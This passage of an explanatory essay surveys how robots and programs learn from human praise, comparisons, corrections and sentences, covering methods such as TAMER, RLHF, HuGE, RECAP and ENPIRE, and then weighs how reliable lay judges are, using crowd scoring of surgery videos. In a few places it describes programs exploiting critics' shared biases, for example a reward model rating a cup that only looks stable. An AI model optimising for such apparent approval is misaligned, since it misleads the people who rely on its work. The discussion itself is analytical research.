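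People who train programs tend to praise more than they blame, as the players of *Sophie's Kitchen* did. Knox and colleagues found the same in every group of two experiments in which students trained Tetris programs with two keys. If the program treats praise as ordinary reward, it can earn more by prolonging a task in which every step brings a little praise. TAMER has a different problem. If the householder kindly presses "good" for a clumsy grip, TAMER's prediction for that grip rises above zero while its predictions for untried grips remain at zero, so the arm repeats the clumsy grip until she marks it down. With Advise, a single "good" from a critic with C at 0.8 makes the program 80% sure that the clumsy grip is right.

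In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 Mechanical Turk workers train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". In about four fifths of the training sessions, workers mostly stayed silent after both right and wrong actions. In about 13%, they punished most mistakes but stayed silent after most successes, and in about 3% they rewarded most successes but stayed silent after most mistakes. The dog still learned 90% of the tasks. Peng and colleagues suggested that the dog was often right without help, so people saw no need to praise it. In an earlier, simpler dog-training task, most people had both rewarded and punished.

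Because critics are so often silent, the program has to interpret silence too. SABL, the algorithm Peng and colleagues use, does this by taking each critic's habits into account. Suppose a critic misjudges one action in ten, praises nine in ten of the actions she thinks are right, and says nothing about nine in ten of those she thinks are wrong. She is silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones, so if both are equally common, there is an 82% chance that an action she says nothing about was wrong. If another critic has the opposite habits, usually punishing mistakes and ignoring successes, there is an 82% chance that the action was right. One version of SABL infers which kind of critic it has from her reactions to actions already known to be right or wrong.

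In the Pac-Man study, volunteers were silent after about 30% of moves, and the program learned faster when it counted silence as approval. This held even when Cederborg and colleagues told the volunteers that silence would mean disapproval. The result may not hold elsewhere, because the recorded games were better than random play and almost any move in them was worth imitating.

Critics also tend to praise less once the task seems learned. When workers in the dog experiment repeated a task, they gave less feedback over time in 70.4% of cases, usually after the dog had already reached its goal. This is harmless with COACH, where silence changes nothing, but it causes problems for a program that counts silence as a reward of zero. If the program expects one "good" for every upright cup and now receives none, its estimate for placing cups upright falls, and it may try something worse. MacGlashan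 and colleagues noted that tiredness could also explain the decline, so they designed their experiment to compare verdicts on a single step.

When people use praise to suggest what to do next, as most players of *Sophie's Kitchen* did, all three algorithms credit the wrong action. If the householder presses "good" while looking at an empty space on the shelf, the algorithms credit whatever the arm was doing at that moment. Cederborg and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier research: a separate button for encouragement, which made people use the rating button more as intended, and an algorithm that can apply feedback to future actions.

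It seems to matter less whether people know that they are teaching. Knox and colleagues told 27 students that the Tetris program was learning from them, and another 30 that they were judging a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often and produced equally good programs. In a second experiment, they made some programs choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent, to draw the trainer back in. This may have produced slightly more feedback from the trainers who were doing well, but over the whole experiment those programs learned less than programs that always chose their best move. Results varied widely between trainers. Of the 79 programs in that experiment, 47 ended up clearing more than 100 lines per game, 23 cleared one at most, and nine fell in between.

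A robot can change how people teach just by appearing to learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in which the robot followed a script and learned nothing during the session. In those studies, the robot's gaze and apparent responses were enough to make people exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing, though this had no effect on what the robot did later.

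### Choosing between two attempts

Comparisons avoid some of these difficulties. Someone who has to pick the better of two clips cannot praise both out of kindness, and her answer depends less on how well she expected the arm to do. Silence is no longer a problem either, since she can say that the clips are equal or that she can't compare them. But her choice shows only which clip is better, and the arm may have broken cups in both.

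The program needs to turn these choices into a score for each attempt. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who proposed in 1952 that each competitor has a strength, a positive number, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths added together. A competitor of strength 3 thus beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Rewards can be negative, so the reward model uses exp(R) as the strength, where R is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip and exp(R) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power R. This is always positive. The probability that the critic prefers clip 1 is then

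P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With no gap, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, P is 1 / (1 + 0.37), so the critic should choose the better clip 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 it is 88%, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, in that a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning.

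To train the reward model, engineers adjust its internal numbers to reduce the *loss*, which for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the critic's choice. Suppose the model scores a clip of an upright cup 1 higher than a clip of a leaning cup. The loss is 0.31 if the householder chooses the upright cup and 1.31 if she chooses the leaning one. When she chooses the upright cup, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other answer. When she chooses the leaning cup, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These changes cancel out if she chooses the upright cup 73% of the time, so the gap settles where the predicted probabilities match how often she makes each choice.

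*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained the policy and the reward model at the same time. The policy played a video game or controlled a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. Meanwhile, people compared pairs of clips of its recent behaviour, and their answers were used to train the reward model further. The system chose the pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most, although in some tasks this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. The contractors who made the comparisons received one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per pair. They did not have to say which moment in a clip had decided their choice, because the reward model can infer this from what the preferred clips have in common over many comparisons.

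The formula assumes that people often choose wrongly between attempts of nearly equal quality but almost never when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, to allow for critics who sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious. When the attempts' scores differ by 5, this lowers the predicted chance that a critic prefers the higher-scoring attempt from 99.3% to 94.4%. It also lowers the loss from a single slip from 5.0 to 2.9, so one careless answer distorts the scores less.

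This correction covers only errors that are equally likely to favour either clip. If 73% of people prefer a cup that looks stable from the kitchen door, the reward model will score it 1 higher than the alternative, whether or not it is stable. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs. If 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, it predicts that 88% will choose A over C. That prediction may fail if people judge one pair by tidiness and another by stability.

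In RLHF for language models, a person compares two whole answers to the same request instead of two clips. TAMER, COACH and Advise date from a period when a person often had to teach a program a small task from scratch. The 2026 robot research described below starts with a *vision-language-action model*, a large program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model has already learned to do most of a task from demonstrations, so the person corrects particular faults.

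### Saying what went wrong

Words can convey far more than a button press, but the program has to connect them to movements. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single sentence can improve the behaviour of a *frozen* model, one whose internal numbers no longer change. After watching a failed attempt, a person writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction (down), a rough size ("more") and a time window (from one second to two). Whenever the robot repeats the task, the system adds a small downward push to the model's movements during that window, after which the model finishes without help.

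First they sorted the failures of two such models on unfamiliar instructions. In about half of the failures, the model had misunderstood the instruction, for example by taking the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle bowl on the table. In roughly another quarter it picked the wrong object, and in 5–7% it completed one step and abandoned the next. In the remaining 22–23% it went to the right place but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. A push can correct only this last kind of failure, because a correction such as "further down" doesn't specify which bowl to take.

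Within that group, the method worked well on a real arm. After Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, it picked up and placed an object in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two set-ups. With one sentence of feedback for each run of ten attempts that had gone badly, it succeeded in all 30. With an unfamiliar object, successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The arm could not plan how to fold a shirt or stack boxes, and it never succeeded at either task, with or without feedback.

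The benefit was smaller in simulation. When the researchers applied corrections only after the robot had failed, the corrections rescued 65 of 139 failed attempts at familiar tasks and 33 of 328 at unfamiliar ones. When they applied a correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures. A fixed push helps when the robot makes much the same mistake every time, but does harm when the mistake is only occasional.

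Writing these sentences demands less of a person than steering does, but she still has to see in which direction the movement was wrong, roughly by how much, and when. A small language model, given the same videos and simple instructions, wrote corrections that fixed none of the failures, even with up to ten attempts at each. Kwon and colleagues concluded that a person's sense of size and timing is what matters. But they wrote all the sentences themselves and ran no study with other users, so it is unknown whether the householder would write equally good ones. The robot also learns nothing from a sentence. It applies the same push each time, and a new task or a moved table requires a new sentence.

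### Taking over the controls

A person can also show the better action when it is needed, by taking control, correcting the arm and handing control back. Unlike demonstrations given beforehand, these corrections cover the situations the program itself gets into. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the program acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, and the program trains on those actions. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the person watches and decides when to step in.

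Either way, the person needs skill again. The householder could see that the cup was about to fall and still make things worse by taking over. Pushing the arm by hand takes less skill, because she only has to know where the gripper should be. The program can copy the path along which she pushed the arm, or it can treat the push as evidence of what she wants. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research on the second approach, including a method that adjusts the weights of a prepared list of features. If the list includes height above the shelf, a downward push raises the weight on staying low, and the arm will also stay low on paths where she never touched it.

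Copying corrections exactly would reproduce the operator's unsteadiness along with her intentions. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured this while an operator corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger. The operator moved some joints in nearly the same way each time and others quite differently, with about three times as much spread in the most variable joint as in the steadiest one. Their system uses the corrections to set limits within which the robot can look for something better:

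1. The frozen model proposes a movement, and a small added policy adjusts it. If the operator steps in, the system records both the proposal and what she did instead.
2. A second program learns to predict, for each joint, how she would change a given proposal and how much her changes vary.
3. Reinforcement learning then looks for adjustments that succeed more often, with a penalty for departing from the predicted correction. For each joint, the penalty is the square of the departure divided by the variance of her corrections.

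Because variance is the square of the spread, the same departure is penalised about nine times as heavily in the steadiest joint as in the most variable one. So the robot stays close to what the operator did where she was consistent, and has more freedom to experiment where she varied. For the phone charger, an operator gives the reward by pressing a button when the plug is in, so there is still a button for "good", but it is used only to judge the attempt as a whole.

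On three real tasks and one simulated one, the robot succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 38.8% for the frozen model alone and 57.5% for a rival method that trained on human corrections without weighing their reliability. Success at hanging up a bag of snacks rose from 0% with the frozen model to 85%. For the charger and cloth-alignment tasks, Zhao and colleagues counted success only on the final, delicate part. Training was also hard work for the operator, who controlled the robot 65.3% of the time in the cloth task.

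BEE measures how consistent an operator is, not whether she is right. Someone who always brings the plug in slightly too high will have very little spread, so the program will hold the robot close to her mistake. Skilled operators are probably both consistent and right, but unskilled ones could easily be one without the other. Zhao and colleagues left tests with several operators for later work.

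A correction also does not show why the person made it. If the householder takes over and moves a mug sideways, she may want it further from the coffee machine or nearer the edge of the tray. In OopsieRecover, Bahety and colleagues' system, the person therefore also gives a reason in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A model that handles both images and text identifies the objects involved and writes a short program with two main parts. One specifies when the correction applies, for example while the mug is close to the plate, and the other penalises what the person objected to, such as tilt.

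The system then checks against the recording that the code gives a higher average cost just before the person took over than while she was in control. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the code. Later, when a similar situation arises, the frozen model proposes several movements, the system predicts where each would move the objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

Because the code refers to mugs and plates rather than joint angles, it still works after someone rearranges the kitchen. After one correction about hitting the steam handle of a coffee machine, the system recognised the danger and avoided it in all ten new simulated scenes. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining the model on at least as many takeovers reached 28%. On real robots, with three to six corrections per task, it completed an average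 of 61.0% of each task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

The method covers only faults visible in the positions of objects. It cannot represent how hard the gripper squeezes, so it could not use the criticism "you're holding it too tightly". It also chooses among a limited set of movements, and if none of them is good, knowing the reason does not help. Passing the check shows that the code fits the recorded takeovers, but other explanations might fit them just as well. The householder could easily supply the reason, but somebody still has to be able to steer the arm.

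## Whether a program can become better than its critics

A program that copies corrections can learn only what the person at the controls can show it. A program that learns from verdicts is not limited in this way, because the householder can approve of a movement she could never make herself. So the arm might in principle become better than she is, depending on what "better" means.

Improvement can mean that the arm succeeds more often than it used to or, in a stronger sense, that it does the task better than any of its critics could. The householder places cups by hand better than almost any robot, so the fair comparison is with how well she could place them using the joystick.

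### How selection adds up

Learning from criticism can make a program better than its critics, because the program searches by trying variations and the critic only selects among them. Greyhound breeding works in a similar way. Breeders cannot outrun their dogs, but they produce faster ones by choosing which dogs have puppies, and the small gains of each generation add up.

Suppose that every placement of a cup has a quality score, and that the arm's attempts scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The better of two attempts scores on average 0.56 points above the arm's average, and the worse one 0.56 points below it. The householder picks one of the two attempts but never demonstrates a movement herself. The arm then centres its next two attempts on her pick. If she always picks the better one, the arm gains an average of 0.56 points per round.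 If she picks correctly only three times in four, the average gain is 0.75 × 0.56 − 0.25 × 0.56, or 0.28 points. At that rate, the arm gains about 5.6 points over 20 rounds.

This calculation does not depend on the critic's skill with the joystick. To improve, the arm needs to keep varying its attempts, and she needs to judge them correctly more often than not. If she is right only half the time, the arm stops improving, and if she is usually wrong, it gets worse. It also stops improving when she can no longer tell its attempts apart, but by then it may be much better at the task than she is.

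Real systems rarely choose the single best attempt and start again from it, but RLHF still separates producing attempts from selecting among them, and the reward model does most of the selecting.

### Backflips and video games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried learning from comparisons on eight simulated robots and seven Atari video games. The judging took between fifteen minutes and five hours, depending on the task. Five hours of judging at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

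All of these tasks already had a written reward. The programs trained by human critics never received it, but the researchers used it to measure success, so the results do not depend on the critics' approval. The researchers also trained some programs directly on the written reward, and others with a simulated critic that always preferred the clip with the higher reward.

With 700 comparisons, the programs nearly matched those trained on the written reward in all eight robot tasks. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On one task, teaching a four-legged robot called Ant to run, people did clearly better than the simulated critic. They had been told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

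The games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In most of them, human labels worked about as well as the simulated critic's, or slightly worse. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even the simulated critic never produced a program as good as one trained on the score. In Qbert, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing in that game.

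In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the program trained on people's labels beat one that the same learning algorithm had trained on the score, though a different algorithm did about as well with the score alone. A program that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns any score to learn from. People also preferred clips in which the car was only getting closer to overtaking. Critics can reward this kind of progress, which a score may not. However, each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the tasks mean little.

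None of this shows a program outdoing its critics, because nobody measured how well the contractors themselves would have played. The backflip experiment comes closer. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. It is hard to imagine anyone demonstrating this by controlling the leg's joints from a keyboard, and Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward for it. But they made these comparisons themselves and judged success only by watching the result. Although they were experts in machine learning, they presumably had no special knowledge of backflips, and most people could probably tell whether a figure had turned over and landed on its foot.

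Critics also had to keep judging while the programs learned. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the program for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. A beginner's play gives a reward model little evidence about the situations that a better player gets into.

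### Critics who only choose where to explore

A reward model turns any consistent mistake by the critics into a target for the policy. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to limit the damage. Its method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), gives the robot a goal, such as a picture of the shelf with a cup at the far end. People influence where the robot explores but not what it learns from exploring.

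1. The system keeps a record of the situations that the arm has reached. From time to time it shows somebody two of them and asks which is closer to the goal.
2. A second program, the *goal selector*, learns from the answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal, using the same formula for comparisons as RLHF.
3. The system picks one of the reached situations as a "breadcrumb". It favours those that the goal selector rates as close to the goal, but rules none out.
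4. The arm uses its current policy to return to the breadcrumb and then moves at random for a while. It therefore explores from the edge of what it can already reach.
5. The system *relabels* the record of the attempt. Whatever situation the arm reached, the record becomes an example of how to reach it, and the policy learns by imitating such examples.

If a robot arm tries to put a cup at the far end of a shelf but leaves it in the middle, the failed attempt is still a correct example of how to put a cup in the middle, whatever a critic thinks of that position. As the arm keeps trying and learning from such examples, it learns to reach more places, eventually including the far end.

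Wrong answers from the critics therefore slow the arm's learning, but they do not teach it to prefer the wrong place, as they could if the same ratings were its reward. Suppose the goal selector puts one situation at a distance of 1 from the goal and another at 3. In the simplest setting, the chance of picking each is proportional to exp(−distance), so the arm explores from the first 88% of the time and from the second 12%. If the critics had the two the wrong way round, the arm would still start about one exploration in eight from the better place.

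Torne and colleagues tested this in a simulated four-room building by adding random errors to a simulated critic's answers. The more errors they added, the longer the program took, but the finished policy was just as accurate. In another test, they stopped training the goal selector partway, and the program still found the goal, though much more slowly.

These tests covered random error, but a bias that critics share could be worse, because the goal selector would become confident in it. If the selector put the better situation at a distance of 9 instead of 3, the arm would explore from there only about once in 3,000 times. Learning would still only be "slower", but a real robot might wear out before it learned the task.

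To test whether real people could guide the search, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 volunteers in 13 countries through acquaintances. A simulated arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The volunteers watched a video of a successful attempt and then compared up to 30 pairs of pictures, which took about two minutes. The program did better with their 2,678 answers than with a simulated critic, or in a repeat with 1,670 answers from only four people. Presumably all the volunteers could recognise an open microwave, though few could have steered the seven-jointed arm themselves.

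The evidence from real robots is thinner. A small robot learned to pick up socks and put them in the right place over 20 to 30 hours, while one person made about 130 comparisons. In the other experiment, the robot learned to draw the letter U over six hours, while one person made 150 comparisons. Both policies started from five imperfect demonstrations. Two people scored the drawing out of ten because there was no automatic measure of success, so that result measures approval.

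HuGE can tolerate mistakes from its critics because they don't define the goal. Somebody has to supply that separately, as a picture or a set of positions. The householder could easily photograph a tidy shelf, but no photograph of a final situation expresses "carry the soup without spilling any" or "don't frighten the cat". Relabelling also ignores how the arm reached a situation, so a route that knocks over a glass is as good an example as any other, unless the broken glass shows in the goal picture. The critics cannot object to the route, because they only judge which situation is closer to the goal.

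### Practising without anyone to tidy up

HuGE returns the robot to its starting position after each attempt, which is easy in simulation but tedious in a real home. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) introduces GEAR, a system that doesn't need these resets. The robot tries to reach the goal, then tries to return to the start, practising in both directions. But a robot stuck behind the sofa may be unable to reach a promising place on the other side of the room. GEAR therefore considers only places the robot has often reached from its current position, and picks the most promising one.

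Balsells and colleagues also compared lay and expert critics in a simulated building with four rooms. They paid 78 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 50 cents each for 12 comparisons, four of which had known answers. They discarded 12 workers who failed these or skipped questions, which left 445 usable answers from 66 people. The program learned as well from these answers as from 752 answers by 29 people at the researchers' own institution, mostly experts in computer science and robotics. It also learned from a single lay critic and from a single expert. Critics only had to judge which of two positions was closer to a goal, so expertise in robotics gave the experts little advantage. The result also covers only the lay critics who remained after screening.

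In experiments with real robots, 40 people gave 453 answers over eight hours while a wheeled robot learned to find its way around furniture, and 22 people gave 200 answers in an hour while an arm learned to push a bowl across a table. Each robot began with about ten demonstrations. A person also had to nudge the bowl out of a corner about every half hour.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

In *π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied criticism to jobs that people are paid to do. Their method, RECAP, starts with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They point out that a policy trained only to imitate can at best match its demonstrations, so RECAP adds practice. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. During some attempts, an expert operator also watches and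 takes over to correct mistakes.

A single label for an attempt lasting several minutes does not show which of its thousands of movements mattered. RECAP therefore trains a value function, a program that predicts from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Each step subtracts one point from the score, and failure subtracts many more. Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot is now on course to finish in 80 steps instead of 100, so the movements in between have an advantage of +20.

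RECAP then marks each movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the policy on all the movements with their marks. When the robot works, the policy's instructions always include "positive", so it produces the kind of movement that had this mark in training. Bad attempts are also useful, as examples of what "negative" means. The system marks every expert correction "positive" without checking it.

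The amount of expert help during practice differed between tasks:

| Task | Practice | Expert corrections during practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 2 rounds of 300 attempts | None | 50% more items folded per hour; over 90% success |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 2 rounds of 600 attempts | None | 97% success |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 2 rounds of 960 attempts | In 360 attempts per round | Twice as many boxes per hour; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
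| Making espresso; folding mixed laundry | Attempts with and without help | Yes | More than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |

The two tasks without corrections come closest to what a householder could teach. People labelled whole attempts, and anyone can see that a collar is facing down without knowing how to steer two robot arms. From these labels alone, the robot learned to avoid a specific mistake it had often made. The largest gains, in espresso and mixed laundry, came from training that also used corrections, so they do not show what labels alone would have achieved. Expert operators had also demonstrated each task before the robot began practising.

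Amin and colleagues did not think that corrections alone would have been enough either. Even experts intervene inconsistently, and a person who takes over when the robot drops a coffee filter does not help it do the rest of the routine faster. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself, while practice refines the details.

The finished system made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. This is strong evidence that it improved in the weaker sense. Amin and colleagues also wanted robots to become faster and more reliable than people operating them by remote control, but they compared the model with earlier versions and other training methods, not with the operators.

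### Beating the person who showed it

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that compares a robot with its teacher. The researchers gave a robot arm a single, rather roundabout 99-step demonstration of inserting a plug. The first version of its policy to succeed in 50 out of 50 attempts took 54 steps.

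A person marked each of the arm's attempts only as a success or a failure, but the arm also became faster because its algorithm discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.97, a success after 99 steps is worth 0.97⁹⁹, or about 0.05, and a success after 54 steps is worth about 0.19, nearly four times as much. RECAP subtracts one point per step, which has a similar effect. In both systems the critic decided what counted as success, and a formula written by the designers rewarded the robot for succeeding sooner. The formula can reward speed because a clock can measure it. It would not teach the arm to insert the plug more gently unless somebody began to mark rough insertions as failures.

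The robot also had to stop following the demonstration. In Liu and colleagues' system, AutoSERL, a set of rules replaces the person who would intervene. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the part of the demonstrated path where it should be, the system usually guides it back. If the arm gets stuck near the socket, the system replays part of the demonstration. This help ends once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. When the researchers left the help on while a robot learned to open a drawer, the robot's performance peaked and then declined.

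AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts at each of six tasks, including hanging up a spoon and plugging in a USB connector, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. On five of them, it needed no more time than an earlier method that used 20 demonstrations and a human standing by. However, the objects were in the same places every time, and Liu and colleagues compared the lengths of the two paths for only one task.

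### When programs write the test

A person still had to mark each of AutoSERL's training attempts. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead used tests written by coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs with little supervision. For each task, people recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and specified how accurate and how fast the test should be. An agent then wrote a test and improved it until it met these requirements.

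To check whether a zip tie is fastened, for example, the agent's program finds the strap and the head in images from two cameras and works out whether the strap passes through the head. It uses two views because the strap can seem to pass through the head when seen from only one side. For a pin that must go into a four-millimetre hole, the test combines the camera image, the height of the gripper and the force on it. The agents also wrote programs that put everything back for the next attempt. After that the test no longer changed, and the agents worked on the policy. They read research papers, rewrote the training code and tried the results on real robots.

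Eight robots and eight agents sharing their discoveries reached a nearly perfect success rate at inserting the pin in about 40 minutes, while one robot and one agent took more than an hour and a half. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count a task as completed if the robot manages it within a fixed number of retries, in this case eight. A robot that succeeded on only 45% of independent tries would also reach 99% by this measure. They chose it because recovering from a mistake is part of the skill, but a robot that needs several tries is of little use where the first failure does the damage. Two of the three agents also failed to push a T-shaped block into position on a real table, although all three had managed it in simulation. Stronger models have since replaced the ones these agents ran on, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

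However, people still supplied the labelled examples, and the agent's test can be no better than those examples. If they included no zip tie that was fastened but cracked, nothing in them would teach the agent or the robot to avoid cracking one. The lay critic now spends a few minutes providing examples instead of giving hundreds of verdicts, but those examples matter more because every later attempt depends on them.

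An automatic test also has to be worth the effort of building it. It easily is for eight identical robots that insert the same pin all day. But the householder has one shelf and a changing collection of cups, and she may decide next week that she wants the glasses at the front. On matters of taste like this, a test could only predict what she would say. A test that reports only success or failure is also little help while the robot almost never succeeds. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each attempt just before the difficult part, with the pin already hovering over the hole. People can also help by recognising progress before there is any success, as they did in Enduro.

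### What these successes have in common

In all of these experiments, the critics or the test could check the outcome almost at once, such as whether a plug was in or a collar faced up. Even the longest tasks, such as assembling a box, were over within about ten minutes, and the label did not depend on anything that happened later. The espresso robot succeeded if it completed every step in 200 seconds without a serious mistake such as a spill, regardless of what a customer thought of the coffee.

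Starting again was also easy, which matters because selection needs many attempts. A simulated robot returns to its starting position instantly, and Torne and colleagues' robot used a drawing board with a built-in eraser. Learning to keep the collar up took 1,200 attempts, which would have been far too expensive if each had required a new shirt.

Most failures, such as a dropped sock, a badly folded shirt or a simulated leg lying on its back, do almost no harm. The calculation with the cups assumes that the arm can make a worse attempt, learn from it and carry on, so it does not work for a task in which one bad attempt injures somebody.

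The robots in HuGE, GEAR, AutoSERL and RECAP also had demonstrations to start from. Torne and colleagues' program could learn from scratch in simulation, but they considered this too slow for a real robot. The help the robots started with ranged from one demonstration of inserting a plug to tens of thousands of hours of general experience. These results give the householder good reason to expect that her verdicts could improve an arm that already puts most cups on the shelf, but much less reason to expect that she could teach an untrained arm by verdicts alone.

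## How reliable lay judgement is

Much of what people might want a program to learn is harder to judge than whether a plug is in its socket. To find out how well non-experts judge harder tasks, researchers have asked them to rate surgery, fiction, and medical and legal advice, and have compared many of their ratings with those of experts.

### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

A critic's *accuracy* is how often she is right about whether an attempt was good. To measure it, researchers need an independent way to tell whether the attempt was good, such as a test, a later outcome or an expert with plenty of time. *Agreement* is how often different critics give the same verdict on the same attempt, and *consistency* is how often one critic gives the same verdict when she judges an attempt again. Researchers can measure agreement and consistency without knowing the right answer, so they often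 report these instead of accuracy.

A plain percentage of agreement can mislead. If two people each approve nine cups in ten at random, they will agree on 82% of the cups, because they both approve 81% and both reject 1%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random critics have a kappa of 0, and critics who always agree have a kappa of 1. If the first pair instead agreed on 91% of the cups, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation measure agreement similarly for larger groups and for scores.

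Critics can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose five people look at a cup from the kitchen door, where they can't see the crack on its far side. All five call it sound, and they do so again the next day. They have a *shared bias*, a mistake that most critics make in the same direction. Someone who walks round the table and sees the crack will lower the group's agreement. *Random error*, such as pressing the wrong button now and then, differs from critic to critic. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, warn that researchers who treat agreement between experts as a sign of correctness will miss blind spots that the experts share.

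Inconsistency does prove error. If a critic judges every cup twice and contradicts herself on 40% of them, one of her two verdicts on each of those cups must be wrong, so at least 20% of all her verdicts are wrong.

The same people can also agree on one question and not on another. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' advice about medicines with a chatbot's. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each judged 70 cases. They preferred the physician's answer in 97% to 100% of cases, with an alpha of 0.94, but their alpha was only 0.49 when they judged which answers contained factual errors. The beginner found errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. If a program learned only from their preferences, the feedback would not show how little they agreed about the errors.

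### Laypeople watching surgeons

Surgery is a good test of whether people can judge what they cannot do, because hardly any layperson can operate. Trainee surgeons need feedback, but experienced surgeons have little time to watch videos of trainees' work. Some hospitals therefore pay online workers small amounts to score the videos on general qualities, such as how well the surgeon's two hands work together.

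Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing in health and medical research*, reviewed 17 studies of this practice. In 16 of them, crowds did as well as experts, meaning that their scores were similar. By then, the American Urological Association and more than twenty large medical centres were using crowds routinely. But the reviewers rated the evidence as low quality, and similar scores do not show that patients recovered better. The studies also measured such different things that the reviewers could combine the results of only two.

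Most of this success came from simple exercises, such as moving pegs from one place to another with surgical instruments. Harder tasks have given much worse results. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 15 surgeons removing a prostate on a robotic simulator. Five had never performed robotic surgery, five had experience of other robotic operations, and five regularly did this one. The researchers took the first five minutes of three parts of each operation, making 45 videos. They explained the scoring to 149 Danish volunteers, each of whom scored ten videos on a scale from 5 to 25. Two experienced surgeons, who had first practised scoring together, scored all 45.

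The volunteers' agreement was 0.29 and their consistency 0.39, compared with 0.61 and about 0.65 for the two surgeons. After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to operate on them. They said yes in 49% of ratings of novices (248 of 503) and 52% of ratings of surgeons experienced in the operation (258 of 493). Someone who used these answers to pick the experienced surgeon from a pair of one novice and one experienced surgeon, tossing a coin whenever the answers were the same, would be right about 51.5% of the time.

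Only one of nine comparisons between groups reached statistical significance. In the part of the operation where the surgeon frees the nerves beside the prostate, the volunteers gave novices an average score of 14.1 and experienced surgeons 17.0. Nine independent comparisons have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The 25 volunteers with some education in health care, such as nurses and care workers, gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' than the other volunteers did.

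Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier crowds did better because their task was easier. A peg exercise mostly tests hand steadiness, and some of those studies compared experts with beginners far less skilled than any real trainee. However, the two surgeons had trained together in scoring and the volunteers had not, which may explain part of the gap. Even the surgeons could not tell the middle group from either of the others.

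Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, tested crowds as judges of real operations to remove a cancerous oesophagus. They cut videos of eight operations into 64 clips, each under ten minutes. More than 30 online workers and two specialists scored each clip for general skill on a scale from 4 to 20. The specialists then watched the full operations, which lasted three and a half hours on average, and scored them with a detailed checklist for this procedure.

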